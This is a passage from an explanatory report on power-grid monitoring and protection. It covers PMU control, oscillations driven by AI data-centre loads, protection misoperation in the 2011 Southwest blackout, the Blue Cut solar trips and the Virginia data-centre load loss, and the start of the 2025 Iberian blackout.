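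x = (HᴴWH)⁻¹ HᴴWz

where W gives accurate meters more weight and Hᴴ is the conjugate transpose of H. The computer solves this in a single step. It can also extend the picture beyond the places with PMUs. If one measures the voltage V₁ at a substation and the current I in a line with impedance Z, the voltage at the far end is approximately V₁ − ZI.

The Tennessee Valley Authority uses a linear estimator that runs as often as its PMUs report. GE Vernova says the linear estimator it sells always produces a solution for the part of the grid that the PMUs can observe. Linear estimators still have part of the weakness that disabled MISO's estimator in 2003, because H depends on which lines are in service. If that information is wrong, a linear estimator may produce a wrong answer where a conventional one would have failed visibly. The software therefore has to check how well the answer fits the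 measurements.

### Using PMUs for automatic control

On December 3, 2017, when demand in Italy was unusually low, two successive generation disconnections set off a 0.293 Hz swing between the north and south of continental Europe that lasted more than ten minutes. Terna, the Italian transmission operator, has since worked with the Electric Power Research Institute and the University of Tennessee on a controller to damp such swings. It takes the frequency from one PMU, with a second as backup, and sends commands to a synchronous condenser, a spinning machine that regulates voltage and has no turbine. The developers wrote in 2025 that the controller was part of Terna's routine operation, but that its contribution to damping would come in the next steps of the project. Their abstract gives no figure for the damping it adds.

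Delay matters here because a damping controller has to push against the swing at the right moment. A delay of τ seconds at frequency f makes it late by 360 × f × τ degrees, and the useful part of its effort shrinks with the cosine of that angle:

| Delay | Lag at 0.293 Hz | Share of the effort that damps the swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11° | 98% |
| 0.5 s | 53° | 60% |
| 0.85 s | 90° | None |
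| 1.7 s | 179° | −100%: the controller makes the swing grow |

A delay of 0.25 seconds removes all the damping of a 1 Hz oscillation. Engineers can partly correct for a constant delay, but unpredictable delays are harder to handle. SCADA data that are up to four seconds old are useless for damping these oscillations.

In North America, Sandia National Laboratories and Montana Tech worked with Bonneville on a similar controller for the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line between Oregon and Los Angeles. The controller compares frequencies that PMUs measure in different parts of the western grid and adjusts the power on the line to counter the swings. Closed-loop tests began in 2016. In 2019 Brian Pierre and colleagues described the controller as the first real-time control system in North America to use PMU feedback from a wide area, and reported that it added significant damping without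 making the grid's response worse in any test. But it was a proof of concept, and engineers chose when to run the tests.

San Diego Gas & Electric uses PMUs more locally, to prevent wildfires. Its scheme detects a broken power line and disconnects it while the wire is still falling. A wire nine metres up takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the ground, which is ample time for a scheme using PMU data to act but far too little for a person.

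### Warnings before an instability

The controllers in Italy and Oregon respond to an oscillation that has already begun. Researchers have also looked for signs that a grid is approaching instability. Many systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as they near a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down. Customers cause small disturbances in a grid all the time by switching things on and off, so PMU data contain a continuous record of its recoveries.

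In the simplest model, a disturbance decays at a rate λ and random pushes have strength σ. The variance of the fluctuations is then σ²/(2λ), and the correlation between two readings τ seconds apart is e^(−λτ). If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per second, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation between readings one second apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An operator could track the variance and the correlation without a model of the grid.

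Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez, Paul Hines and Christopher Danforth tested the idea in 2012 on two small simulated grids and on recordings from August 10, 1996. The indicators rose minutes before the western grid broke up. In 2014 Goodarz Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues found that slowing also occurred in other models, but sometimes only when the grid was already very close to its limit. The variance of voltage gave a more consistent early warning of voltage collapse.

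One historical collapse and a set of simulations are not enough to estimate the false-alarm rate in ordinary operation, and this rate would have to be extremely low. If software checked the indicator once a minute and gave a false alarm one time in 10,000, operators would see about 53 false alarms a year. If a real collapse threatened once in ten years, they would see more than 500 false alarms for each real one.

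The indicators can also rise for harmless reasons. If gusty wind doubles the strength of the random pushes, the variance quadruples even though the grid is no less stable. They may also miss a sudden change. The New York grid in 1965 was not drifting slowly towards instability before the relay at Beck operated. The indicators are therefore better suited to prompting an engineer to investigate than to disconnecting customers.

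### Why most of these systems still only monitor

Around 2015, Overholt and colleagues wrote that companies were confident in PMU tools for studying events afterward but less willing to depend on them in the control room. They named two obstacles to critical uses: securing the data and networks against attack, and providing backup time sources along the whole measurement chain. Norwegian control-room operators had until then been reluctant to adopt applications based on PMU data.

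Timing remains a concern because most PMUs rely on GPS, whose weak signals an attacker can jam or imitate. An imitation signal that shifted one clock by a millisecond would add 21.6° to the measured angle between two places. That would be a puzzling reading on a display, but an automatic scheme that opens lines at 20° would disconnect a healthy path. Bonneville is testing ways to distribute time over its own communications network, which must be accurate to 1 microsecond. By 2025 its equipment had met this target in the laboratory and on a simulated network, but Bonneville had not yet tested it at full scale on the real grid.

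Bad data are a more ordinary problem. Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, found several kinds of data fault when it brought a PMU system into its control room, and its engineers wrote a troubleshooting guide to trace them. A PMU may flag its own reading as bad, but a concentrator can also add a flag when it loses data on the way, and the two faults need different repairs. An automatic scheme would also have to decide within milliseconds whether to use a reading, switch to a backup or do nothing.

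Operators may have good data and still not know what to do. Dominion's operators wanted to see only alarms that came with a procedure, such as calling a power plant or changing generation. The system therefore shows them a shorter list than it shows engineers, who also investigate small local oscillations. The industry has not yet agreed on which alarms operators should act on. In April 2026, Follum's *NASPI Update* reported that a task force was drafting a request for a NERC standard that would require real-time stability monitoring. Follum's next *NASPI Update*, in July, listed a NERC group still seeking volunteers to write guidance on distinguishing harmless oscillations from those that need action.

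### Oscillations from AI data centres

AI data centres have made that guidance more urgent. A conventional data centre runs many unrelated tasks, so their changes in power use largely cancel out. Training a large AI model keeps thousands of processors in step, repeatedly computing at high power and then drawing less while they exchange results. If 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kW, their total varies by 10 MW when they are in step, but typically by about 100 kW when they vary independently, because the sum of independent variations grows with the square root of their number.

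*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training cycle usually produces oscillations between 0.1 and 1 Hz. Large grids naturally oscillate at frequencies in this range, so a data centre could drive a grid oscillation as the Florida turbine did in 2019. Unlike the turbine, which was faulty, a data centre can produce these swings for as long as it trains a model. Faster variations within the computing phase, which can reach 5 to 59 Hz, may twist the shafts of nearby generators and gradually wear them out.

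Field evidence for the slower kind is still limited. Dominion's PMUs revealed a steady 1 Hz oscillation that appeared only near data centres, but in early 2025 the company was still investigating the cause. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) reports that, on a modelled grid, data-centre demand varying at about 1 Hz drove an oscillation at the same frequency, which unstable modes of the grid reinforced. The swings spread between regions, although natural oscillations near that frequency usually stay local.

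Several grid companies have proposed limits, which Chatterjee and colleagues summarise:

| Company | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| American Transmission Company | 25 MW peak to peak for oscillations above 0.1 Hz |
| ERCOT (Texas) | No repeated changes of more than 10 MW within 5 seconds |
| Long Island Power Authority | 3.5 MW for oscillations between 5 and 55 Hz |
| Alberta Electric System Operator | 0.16 MW either way for sub-synchronous oscillations |

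A company has to measure the oscillations correctly to enforce such limits, and PMUs have trouble with fast ones. In October 2024 a cryptocurrency-mining data centre in Texas caused an oscillation that a PMU recorded as 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz. A fault recorder there, which stores the waveform itself, showed 50 MW at about 23 Hz.

The PMU reported the wrong frequency because it sent only 30 reports a second, which can correctly represent oscillations only up to 15 Hz. Faster oscillations appear at a false, lower frequency, as a spinning wheel on film can seem to turn slowly. The 23 Hz oscillation therefore appeared at 7 Hz, the difference between 30 and 23. Real oscillations at 7, 37 and 53 Hz would look the same, so an engineer can't determine the true frequency from the reported one.

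The size was wrong because of the window. It suppresses anything far from 60 Hz, and a fast oscillation in the size of a wave consists of extra components on either side of 60 Hz. For a 20 Hz oscillation these lie at 40 and 80 Hz. Chatterjee and colleagues fed test signals into a commercial PMU in its two standard modes, P class for fast response and M class for better rejection of unwanted frequencies:

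| True oscillation | At 30 reports a second | At 60 reports a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | Correct size | Correct size |
| 8 Hz | Nearly correct in P class, smaller in M class | 9% too small |
| 15 Hz | Not visible | Too small, especially in M class |
| 27 Hz | Not visible | 72% too small in P class, almost invisible in M class |

The international standard for PMUs guarantees accuracy only up to 2 Hz in P class and 5 Hz in M class. Above a modest reporting rate, more frequent reports do not raise these figures. In one simulation, Chatterjee and colleagues applied Long Island's limit to a 4.8 MW oscillation at 20 Hz. The waveform data showed a violation, but PMU data at 120 reports a second put the oscillation below 3.5 MW. Long Island's rule does not allow PMU data for this purpose. Ou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability and Limitation Analysis of PMU Data and Phasor Concept*,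 also found that filtering weakens oscillations above 5 Hz and that low reporting rates distort them.

Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2026) replied in *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* that a PMU can still detect an oscillation whose size it underestimates. The window reduces the background noise at a given frequency by the same factor as the oscillation, so the oscillation stands out as clearly as before. They confirmed this in simulations with 60 seconds of data at a time. A detector that examined each frequency separately found an 8 Hz oscillation almost every time. One that added up everything from 1 to 15 Hz found it less than 20% of the time, because the window barely reduces noise at lower frequencies and that noise masked the oscillation. At exactly 10 Hz, their six-cycle window removes the oscillation entirely, and no detector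 can recover it.

Mishra and colleagues set their detectors to give a false alarm in 10% of cases. At that rate, a control room that examined one frequency at one PMU every minute would get 144 false alarms a day, so operators would need a much higher threshold and would miss more weak oscillations. The argument also assumes that the noise enters before the window is applied. Noise that enters later, for example when the PMU rounds its results, does not shrink with the oscillation and could hide it.

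The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Mishra and colleagues accept that PMUs underestimate the size of fast oscillations. PMUs can still alert a company to many of these oscillations, but because the limit is set in megawatts, the company needs waveform data to judge whether a data centre has exceeded it.

Waveform data are hard to move. In a pilot at Dominion, recorders at 66 substations took 16 samples per cycle and produced about 3.9 terabytes a day, which would take almost nine hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second link. One alternative is to analyse the waveform in the substation and send only a summary to the control room. Faster PMUs would help to some extent. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that NERC sees better accuracy at 120 or 240 reports a second, and that the Southwest Power Pool plans to require higher-resolution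 recorders. It adds that even accurate readings at the grid connection may not reveal why demand fell, because a pause in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical.

Grid companies also lack reliable models of these customers. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and similar loads. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC had reviewed about 33,000 MW of operating data centres, and that existing models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance. In July federal regulators ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. NERC had warned of oscillations and sudden drops in demand that develop within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. *NERC,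 PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November.

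## Protection that acts wrongly, in conflict or all at once, since 2011

When a data centre suddenly stops drawing power from the grid, its own protective equipment has usually switched the servers to backup power. This protects the servers, but the grid has to absorb the loss of demand. Solar plants and special protection schemes can do similar harm. Since 2011, official inquiries have traced several large disturbances to protection that worked as its owners had set it to.

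### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

On the afternoon of September 8, 2011, a technician in Arizona was isolating a bank of capacitors on a 500 kV line that carried power west towards San Diego. He wrote the time for step 6 of his instructions beside step 8 and resumed at step 9, skipping the step that would have diverted current from the switch he opened next. The switch arced, the arc caused a short circuit, and relays tripped the line at 15:27:39. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico had no power.

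FERC (the U.S. federal energy regulator) and NERC investigated the blackout jointly (FERC and NERC, 2012). The line was carrying 1,391 MW, well below its limit of 1,800 MW, and had tripped as recently as July without causing a cascade. This time most of its flow moved to Path 44, five 230 kV lines that enter the San Diego area from the north at the San Onofre nuclear plant. An automatic scheme there was set to disconnect all five if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps.

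| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500 kV line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Two transformers at Coachella Valley trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | The Ramon transformer trips; 444 MW of nearby load follows | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers around Yuma trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A 161 kV line into the Imperial Valley trips | 8,400 |
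| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme trips the S Line | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme disconnects Path 44 | None |

Ordinary overload relays caused much of the early disruption. About 12% of the lost line's flow went through the 92 kV network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility east of San Diego, and loaded the two Coachella Valley transformers to 130% of their normal rating. IID had set their relays to trip at about 127%, which left its operators less than 40 seconds to respond. The relay standard that followed the 2003 blackout sets a minimum of 150%, but IID did not treat these transformers as part of the high-voltage grid because their lower side was below 100 kV. The Ramon transformer lasted about four minutes longer because its relay was mistakenly set at 207% instead of the 120% that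 IID had intended.

### Two schemes in conflict

The S Line is a 230 kV line between IID and the San Diego network. Its protection scheme was meant to stop flows into IID from overloading a transformer at El Centro. When the flow passes 269 MW, the scheme trips generators just across the border in Mexico, and at 289 MW it trips the line itself.

This makes sense if output from those generators is overloading the line. On September 8, however, IID was drawing power through the S Line because it had lost its other connections, and San Diego needed the same generators. After the scheme tripped them, San Diego had to import the missing power over Path 44. Four seconds later the scheme tripped the S Line, which removed IID's demand from Path 44, but the current was already too high for that to be enough.

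The transformer at El Centro was in no danger, as it was carrying 38% of its normal rating and its own relay would not have tripped it below 178%. Since the companies installed the scheme, IID had also added another transformer there, and San Diego's utility had made changes at one of its substations. Together, these upgrades had resolved both of the problems the scheme was meant to address.

FERC and NERC simulated what would have happened if the scheme had behaved differently:

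| Action of the S Line scheme | Current on Path 44 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the generators, then the line (actual) | 8,700 amps | San Diego separates and blacks out |
| Trips only the generators | Above 8,000 amps | San Diego separates |
| Does nothing | Above 8,000 amps | San Diego separates |
| Trips only the line | About 7,730 amps | IID blacks out; San Diego probably keeps power |

So switching the scheme off would not have saved San Diego. It had a useful action available, but it took a harmful one first.

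The San Onofre scheme belonged to Southern California Edison, which classed it as a "safety net" against extreme events. It had never acted before. Its threshold was 8,000 amps, or about 3,100 MW, and nobody was monitoring the flow against it. California's grid operator was monitoring Path 44's limit of 2,500 MW. The operator believed it had 30 minutes to bring the flow back below that limit, and called on generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start.

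San Diego Gas & Electric estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers in two and a half minutes, but no one asked it to. If the current had fallen in proportion to the load, it would have dropped by roughly 600 amps, not quite enough to bring it from 8,700 amps to below 8,000. To be confident of success, operators would have had to act earlier or disconnect more customers.

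The separation left San Diego, Yuma and the Mexican state of Baja California in an island that had just lost over 3,000 MW of imports. Every stage of load shedding operated, and frequency paused at about 57.2 Hz, but three generators in San Diego had relays set to trip at 57.3 Hz. In Baja California, load shedding removed 512 MW of demand while generators producing about 590 MW tripped, so the shortage there grew. Planners had also failed to coordinate generator relays with load shedding in 2003.

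The two San Onofre reactors shut down as well, although they had stayed connected to the part of the western grid that was still running. Their turbines sped up briefly when the grid split, and the turbine controls treated this as a fault. The shutdown happened to help the rest of the western grid, because it removed 2,300 MW from a surplus of 3,400 MW.

### What nobody had reviewed

IID had not studied how to coordinate the S Line scheme with its other protection, and San Diego Gas & Electric had checked only its own side. Southern California Edison had done no coordination studies for the San Onofre scheme. Both schemes had escaped regional review because WECC, the western regional body, defined special protection schemes more narrowly than NERC did, leaving out "safety nets" and "local area" schemes. One of the two schemes fell into each class.

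FERC and NERC also simulated the San Onofre scheme acting by accident on a normal day. They found that San Diego's voltage could collapse when its load was above 3,500 MW, as it had been for 851 hours in 2010. For about a tenth of that year, a single false action could have blacked out the area the scheme was meant to protect. They recommended that the scheme's owners consider taking it out of service until they had checked the risk. According to the simulation, San Diego would have kept its power on September 8 without the scheme, with only minor overloads.

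The inquiry made 27 recommendations. NERC's president then wrote a letter raising eight broader concerns, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*.

### The Blue Cut fire and the false frequency reading

On August 16, 2016, a wildfire reached a group of major transmission lines northeast of Los Angeles and caused 15 short circuits, all of which the relays cleared normally. But at 11:45, after a fault that lasted about 40 milliseconds, solar plants across southern California cut their output by 1,178 MW, even though the fault had not disconnected any of them.

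NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the lost solar generation to inverters that tripped after wrongly detecting a frequency of 57 Hz or less. The western grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, and the loss of solar generation caused that drop.

The inverters misread a distorted wave. A short circuit can abruptly shift the timing of the voltage wave at a solar plant, and an inverter that infers frequency from a very short stretch of wave cannot tell such a shift from a change in speed. If the wave jumps by Δφ degrees during a measurement lasting T seconds, the apparent change in frequency is

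Δf = Δφ / (360 × T)

These inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds. Over that interval (T = 0.01 s), a backward phase jump of 10.8° looks like a fall in frequency of 3 Hz, from 60 to 57. Over 0.1 s, the same jump looks like a fall of 0.3 Hz, which would not trip anything.

The reading was also physically impossible. A fall of 3 Hz in 10 milliseconds is 300 Hz per second. The inertia equation gives a fall of only 7.5 Hz per second for a 60 Hz grid with H = 4 s that loses its entire supply. An inverter could have rejected the reading for that reason alone, or waited a few cycles for the wave to settle.

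Different manufacturers had made the same choice partly because many of them misread a NERC standard meant to keep generators connected. The standard sets frequency limits within which a generator must not trip. For the western grid, its table listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. This meant that a generator was allowed to trip immediately at those frequencies, but many manufacturers thought it was required to.

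Another 450 MW or so was lost when inverters stopped supplying current while voltage was more than 10% below normal. These inverters stayed connected and resumed by themselves, but took about two minutes to return to full output. About 100 MW more tripped for reasons the manufacturers had not yet explained. All these figures come from SCADA readings about four seconds apart, so the true loss may have been larger.

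California's operators then searched their records, and NERC lists eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. Manufacturers agreed to add a delay to the frequency trip. NERC recommended that inverters that pause for low voltage start recovering within five seconds.

The delay fixed one problem but did not end the losses. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes an event caused by another wildfire on October 9, 2017. The false frequency readings did not recur, but some inverters still paused when voltage was low, and others tripped on brief voltage spikes. NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) covers two more losses after line faults.

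### 1,500 MW of data centres in northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Many line faults are temporary, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it three times from each end, but this fault was permanent. NERC's incident review, published in January 2025, lists six short circuits in 82 seconds. The relays worked correctly each time, and each short circuit lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds. During each one, voltage in the area dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal.

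About 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid during those 82 seconds, although no utility had disconnected it. Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which run the servers on batteries during a dip and then return them to the grid. Some are set to treat three dips within a minute as a sign that the grid is unreliable. Their controls then move the data centre to backup power and keep it there until someone switches it back by hand.

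This rule is reasonable for a single building, but the same dips reached all the data centres in the area, so many counters reached three together. If the six faults had been evenly spaced, they would have been about 16 seconds apart. A rule of three in a minute would then have acted after about 33 seconds, while a rule of five in a minute would not have acted at all.

Frequency in the eastern grid rose to 60.047 Hz, which is harmless in a grid that large. Voltage rose locally, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks to bring it down. The grid easily withstood the event, but planners had not considered that 1,500 MW of demand could disappear at once.

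NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024 and issued an alert in September 2025 that asked companies to study how these customers respond to faults. Its highest-level alert and the federal order for mandatory standards followed in 2026. Much of this work concerns "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a short dip.

### How identical settings turn many devices into one

Under the N-1 rule, sixty data centres of 25 MW each count as separate small elements, but they behave like a single 1,500 MW element if they have the same setting and experience the same dip.

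Statistics can express the cases in between. Suppose n sites are equally likely to drop out during a disturbance, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for independent sites to 1 for sites that always act together. The share of sites that drops out then varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sites. With 60 sites, ρ = 0.1 reduces this number to about 9, and ρ = 0.5 reduces it to about 2. So even a modest shared tendency removes most of the safety in numbers. The average loss stays the same, which makes the problem hard to see in ordinary records. If each site has a 5% chance of dropping out, three do so on average in either case. But independent sites will practically never all leave together, and perfectly correlated ones will do so in one disturbance out of 20.

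Buying from several suppliers does not necessarily stop protection from acting wrongly all at once. According to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), the Blue Cut event involved 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers. They had no common owner or product, but they worked from the same standard.

Staggered settings work for load shedding because each stage reduces the power shortage that would trigger the next. But a data centre that disconnects during a voltage dip does not help end the dip, and an inverter that trips on a false reading does not correct its neighbour's reading. If all the data centres or inverters meet the condition for disconnecting, staggering only spreads the disconnections over time. For brief faults, it is better for them all to stay connected until the relays have cleared the fault.

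Waiting leaves the owner's device exposed for longer if the trouble turns out to be real. The owner bears that risk while everyone on the grid benefits, which is a good reason for mandatory rules.

### PRC-012-2, the rule for special protection schemes

In 2011 North America had no common rule for reviewing special protection schemes. NERC had proposed three standards on the subject, but in 2007 FERC set them aside because they left each region to write its own procedure. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), known as Order 837, approved a single replacement, PRC-012-2, with a transition period of about three years. The text of the standard, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, contains nine requirements:

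| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before service | The owner submits the design and supporting studies; the reliability coordinator has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve any problems to get approval |
| At least every five years | The planning coordinator checks that the scheme still works and does not interact badly with other schemes or protection |
| Within 120 days of acting, or failing to act | The owner takes part in an analysis of whether the scheme responded correctly and whether it did any harm |
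| Within six months of finding a defect | The owner submits a plan to correct it, and must then carry out the plan |
| At least every six years | The owner tests the scheme in operation |
| Every year | The reliability coordinator updates a database of all schemes |

The review before service also applies when a company changes a scheme's function or retires it.

The five-yearly check includes tests for both kinds of error. If one component fails when the grid needs the scheme, the grid must still meet its normal performance requirements. If one faulty component sets the scheme off by accident, the grid must remain stable, avoid a cascade, and keep equipment loadings and voltages within limits. NERC told FERC that a separate planning standard has companies assume that all schemes operate correctly, so they have to consider scheme failures under PRC-012-2.

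If these requirements had been in force in 2011, they would probably have caught the San Onofre scheme. Operating it by accident under high load could have blacked out San Diego, so the owner would have had to design the scheme so that no single faulty component could trigger it. The S Line scheme is a harder case because it neither failed nor acted by accident. Only the check for interactions would have applied, and planners would have found the conflict only if they had simulated a day when IID had lost most of its other connections.

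The western region had 192 protection schemes in 2011, which make 18,336 pairs to check for conflicts. Planners can dismiss most pairs because the schemes are far apart, but the two schemes that conflicted in 2011 belonged to different utilities and monitored different lines.

The rule also has lighter requirements for "limited impact" schemes, which cannot cause or contribute to a cascade by acting accidentally or failing to act. They are exempt from the tests for single component failures and need testing in operation only every 12 years. According to Order 837, existing western schemes in the "local area" class, where WECC had put the S Line scheme, would count as limited impact if they had passed regional review. The planning coordinator has to confirm at least every five years that a scheme still qualifies as limited impact, but the definition does not mention harm from a scheme that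 works as designed, which is what the S Line scheme caused in 2011.

PRC-012-2 does not cover the equipment involved in the other two events, because solar inverters' trip settings and data centres' dip counters are not special protection schemes, even when a thousand of them act together on the same signal.

### Do schemes make cascades smaller or larger?

Rangarajan and Roald (2023), in *Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes*, tested this on a standard model grid with 24 buses and 2,850 MW of load. They stressed the grid by reducing most line ratings to 80% of their usual values, then compared three ways of running it. The cheapest ignored the N-1 rule. The most cautious met the rule without a remedial action scheme. The third used a software-designed scheme that monitors one line and trips a 155 MW generator if the line overloads.

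| | Cost of generation | Line losses that led to a cascade, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring N-1 | $61,001 | 9 |
| With the scheme | $62,784 | 0 |
| Meeting N-1 without a scheme | $68,197 | 0 |

The scheme prevented every cascade and saved about three-quarters of the extra cost of full N-1 operation. This was at the load for which the software had designed it. Rangarajan and Roald then kept the total load the same but redistributed it at random among the buses:

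| Random change at each bus, before rescaling | Cases with a workable starting point, out of 100 | Cases in which the scheme's action was too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% either way | 68 | 3 |
| Up to 50% either way | 55 | 16 |

The bottom row counts only the loss of the line that caused the worst overload. In another 11 of those 55 cases, the same loss overloaded lines that the scheme did not monitor, and a cascade followed. In total, 27 of the 55 cases, about half, ended in a cascade. The worst cascade cut off 1,014 MW, more than a third of the load.

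The scheme therefore reduced or enlarged cascades depending on what it was compared with. Adding it helps a great deal on a grid run without regard for N-1. If the grid already meets N-1, using the scheme to send more power over the same lines saves money but adds a risk of cascades on days when conditions differ from those it was designed for. The second comparison is more relevant because operators usually install schemes for the extra capacity. Rangarajan and Roald suggest designing for several load patterns or recalculating the scheme's action as conditions change, much as arming does.

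The model leaves out voltage collapse, loss of synchronism and accidental operation of the scheme. It also has only one scheme, so it could not have reproduced the 2011 conflict. The load shifts of up to 50% are probably larger than most grids would see before someone updated the settings. The results are good evidence that a scheme can fail outside its design conditions, but they don't show how often this happens on real grids.

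### Perrow's argument and the replies

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to expect trouble of this kind. He classified systems by their complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, failures interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows fast from the last, with little slack for recovery. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have serious accidents however well people run it. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

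On this view, safety devices can also cause accidents, because each one adds parts and connections that create new ways to fail. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a metal plate that designers had added late for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. He also argued that people use up the margin that a safety device creates, for example when ships with radar sail faster in fog. Grid operators do the same when they send more power over the same lines because a protection scheme monitors them.

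Perrow's chart shows power grids as tightly coupled but fairly linear, near dams and away from nuclear plants, so he did not place them among the systems most prone to normal accidents. In a linear system, failures spread in an expected order that operators can follow. That describes the 2003 overloads in Ohio better than the events of 2011, when a protection scheme for one transformer in the Imperial Valley raised the current at San Onofre, where another scheme cut off San Diego. North America has hundreds of such schemes, so grids may have moved towards the complex side of Perrow's chart.

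Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited constant training, overlapping checks and letting whoever knew most make the decision. Emery Roe and Paul Schulman later studied the control room of California's grid operator, including during the state's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. They found that skilled operators kept the grid running by improvising when the formal plans no longer fitted.

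Scott Sagan objected that good records can hide luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a series of near-accidents with U.S. nuclear weapons, some of which involved the warning and safety systems. In 1999, Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's two properties are too loosely defined to test and that Perrow's theory explains few real accidents.

The 2011 blackout supports parts of both positions. The two schemes interacted in the way Perrow describes, but the interaction could be understood. FERC and NERC reproduced it in a simulation, and the utilities could have done so beforehand if anyone had required it. A shared review of schemes resembles the overlapping checks that La Porte and Roberts recommend. Perrow's argument is stronger against the claim that such a review will find every problem, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of schemes.

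The control room that Roe and Schulman admired was also in charge of Path 44 on September 8. Its operators saw the overload and were working to reduce it, but nobody had told them that a scheme would act at 8,000 amps. Operators can work around automatic protection only if they know what it will do and have time to respond. They would have had several minutes at San Onofre, but only 10 milliseconds before the inverters acted during the Blue Cut fire.

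## The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power even though their automatic defences worked as designed. Those defences disconnect customers when frequency falls, but the problem that day was high voltage. By the time frequency fell far enough to trigger them, rising voltage had already tripped a large amount of generation. Bialek puts the number of people who lost supply at 55 million. Digital Substation reports that all demand was lost, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

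ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, and the panel published its final report on March 20, 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, attributes the blackout to several interacting weaknesses, most of them in how Spain controlled voltage.

### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

Late that morning, wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity, mostly in the southwest, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Only ten conventional plants were regulating voltage continuously, and few of them were in the south. A fire had disabled another conventional plant.

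At 12:03 voltage and power began to swing at 0.63 Hz, and continued for about five minutes. Bialek attributes this to the faulty controls of a solar plant that the investigators did not name. At 12:19 a slower, well-known oscillation began at 0.21 Hz, in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) reports that the flow between Spain and France varied by 1,480 MW from peak to peak. Rouco puts the damping ratio in both episodes at about 1%, whereas Spanish rules require 5%. At 1%, a swing shrinks by only 6% per cycle.

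Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, followed a procedure it had agreed with its French counterpart. It reconnected ten 400 kV lines, reduced exports to France and set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power. Because voltage had dipped during the swings, it also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations died away, but most of these steps also raised the voltage.

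An invented example shows why reconnecting a line has this effect. Suppose a 400 kV line has a reactance of 30 ohms and its capacitance produces 60 Mvar. At 1,000 amps, or about 690 MW, its magnetic field consumes

3 × I² × X = 3 × 1,000² × 30 = 90 Mvar

so the line is a net consumer of 30 Mvar. If operators connect an identical line beside it, each carries 500 amps and consumes a quarter as much, 22.5 Mvar. Each line is now a net producer of 37.5 Mvar. The pair produces 75 Mvar where the single line consumed 30. Reducing exports also lowers the current, so it has a similar effect without adding a line.

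Operators had left many of those lines open to hold voltage down. According to Rouco, about 27% of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain was open for this reason at 9:00 that morning. Reconnecting lines was the right response to an oscillation, but it would make high voltage worse.

### How each trip led to the next

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages were below 420 kV. Large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Spanish rules had these plants run at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to their active power, whatever the voltage did. Albustami and Taha, in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate the effect for a power factor of 0.98:

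ΔQ = ΔP × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 500 × 0.2 = 100 Mvar

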